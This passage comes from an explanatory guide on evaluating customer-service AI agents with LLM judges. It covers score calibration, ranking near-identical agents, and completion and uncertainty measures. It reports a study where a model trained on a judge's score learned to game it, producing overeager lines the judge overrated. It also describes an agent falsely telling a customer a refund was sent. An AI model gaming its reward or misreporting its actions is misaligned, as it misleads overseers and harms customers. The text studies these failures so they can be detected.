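Züfle and colleagues propose a fixed set of 32 anchor conversations from CANDOR, whose speakers had rated their own conversations. Each new judge scores the anchors, and a linear formula then gives its scores the same mean and standard deviation as the speakers' ratings:

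calibrated score = 0.785 + (0.094 / s) × (raw score − m)

The speakers' success scores for the anchors have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094, and the judge's scores for the same anchors have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. If a judge has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw 8 becomes 0.879. For a harsher judge with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, a raw 5 becomes 0.879.

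The formula multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant, so it can't change the order of the conversations, even where the judge scored a bad one above a good one. The correlation between the judge's scores and the speakers' ratings also stays the same.

The researchers then applied the formula, without refitting it, to the flight-booking calls. The average distance between the judges' sets of scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. The judges were now using a common scale, but they were no better at telling which of two calls had gone better. Anchors are useful when a shop changes judges and wants to continue the same chart, but they don't replace checking whether the judge is right.

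### Choosing between similar agents

Companies often use a judge to decide which version of an agent to release. For this decision, the ranking of the versions by average score matters more than the scores themselves. In the GAUGE study, Bodhwani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the ranking of the 25 agents by the database checks and the ranking by Claude Opus 4.8 with the supervisor prompt.

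That high figure depends on the agents' wide range of success rates, from 28% to 87%. When two agents' rates differed by at least 10 points, the judge ranked the worse one higher in only 0.9% of pairs. When the gap was smaller, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. For pairs within 5 points, the error rate was 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of these errors may come from the database checks. Each agent's success rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so the agent with the slightly lower rate isn't always the worse one. The 31% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%, but neither uncertainty shows that the judge can be trusted with close pairs.

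Averaging four judges did not reduce this error. The error fell to 14.8% when the method gave no verdict on pairs of agents whose average scores were close enough for the difference to be chance, but the method then ranked only 31% to 49% of the close pairs. The 14.8% matches 4 mistakes in 27 pairs, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. The company would still have to run the database checks or a live test for the pairs without a verdict.

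Bodhwani and colleagues also tried to correct the judge, but failed. They reweighted the simulated customers' personalities so that the judge's ranking matched the database checks more closely. This raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.80, but on personalities left out of the fitting it was 0.68, lower than the original 0.71. Combining the four judges with fitted weights did no better than the best single judge, and did worse on agents left out of the fitting.

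As with shared error rates, a correction fitted to one set of conversations may not suit another. The researchers therefore recommend finding out where the judge can be trusted and using it only there. The kettle shop could let its judge reject clearly worse versions. It could repeat the database checks when it changes the judge or the simulated customers, or when it has to choose between close candidates.

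### Tuning an agent to the judge's score

Once a company has a judge, it can keep changing its agent until the score stops rising. Nubank's team did this by hand, fixing the failures its checks found. A training program can do it automatically by rewarding a model for every reply the judge scores highly. The danger is that the score rises because the model has learned to produce whatever the judge overrates.

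Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) documented this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A judge based on the same model compared each generated line with the person's actual line and gave it a total of up to 2 points for similar meaning and complete information.

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for a model that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. The researchers also measured the average log-probability that each model gave to the real lines, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction. Two annotators then compared the models' lines with the real ones, without knowing which were which, and chose the more natural:

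| Model | Log-probability of real lines | Preferred to the real line |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained on the judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Trained on the real lines, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained on the real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Training on the judge's score made the model worse by both measures. In 100 comparisons, the annotators never preferred the model's lines, which had become long and overeager, full of needless affirmations and irrelevant details. Reasoning helped when the model was trained to match real people but hurt when it was trained to raise the judge's score.

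The judge was small, and a stronger one would be harder to exploit. Writing a natural line of small talk also differs from resolving a complaint. But this judge could compare each line with the real one, which a customer service judge can't do. The researchers had also dropped criteria on which the judge agreed poorly with people. Checking a judge before training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work on the replies that training produces.

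If the kettle shop tuned its agent to a judge that reads only the chat, a cheerful "your 40 dollars is on its way!" would score well whether or not the payment had gone through. Tuning would favour versions of the agent that write this more often, so the judge's specificity would fall as the score rose. The shop can detect this by labelling new conversations after each round of tuning and measuring the judge's error rates again.

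### Measures that need no judge

A completion flag is an automatic measure that records whether a conversation reached a normal end. Bodhwani and colleagues tested one on their 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the four weakened ones. The flag cost nothing, and its correlation with the database checks was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the judge.

The flag worked well on the weakened versions because most of them failed by stopping too early. The 25 ordinary agents rarely failed that way, so the flag missed nearly all their failures, and its correlation fell to 0.51. The flag is still useful as an alarm. If an update to the kettle agent makes it stop mid-conversation, the flag will show it within hours, without any judged transcripts.

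In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) describe a method that can detect some unfinished conversations even when they aren't cut short. They train a language model on a company's own conversations, with an end marker added after the last reply in each one. They then give the model a conversation without the marker and let it continue. The conversation counts as complete if the model predicts the marker. If it writes more turns instead, something was probably left undone, and the extra turns suggest what was missing.

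A second measure detects uncertainty. A program lists every reply that the model has a reasonable chance of giving to a message. If the kettle agent could easily have answered either "Friday" or "in two weeks" when asked about the refund, at least one of those answers is probably wrong, and the shop can flag the conversation without knowing which.

Neither measure needs human labels, but the completeness measure assumes that most conversations succeed. If the kettle agent regularly forgets to say when the money will arrive, the model will learn that such conversations are normal. Soroka and colleagues also created most of their incomplete examples by cutting finished conversations short, and these examples are easier to recognise than many real failures. If the agent falsely reports a refund and the customer says thank you, the conversation ends just like a successful one, so the model would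 probably predict the end marker there too.
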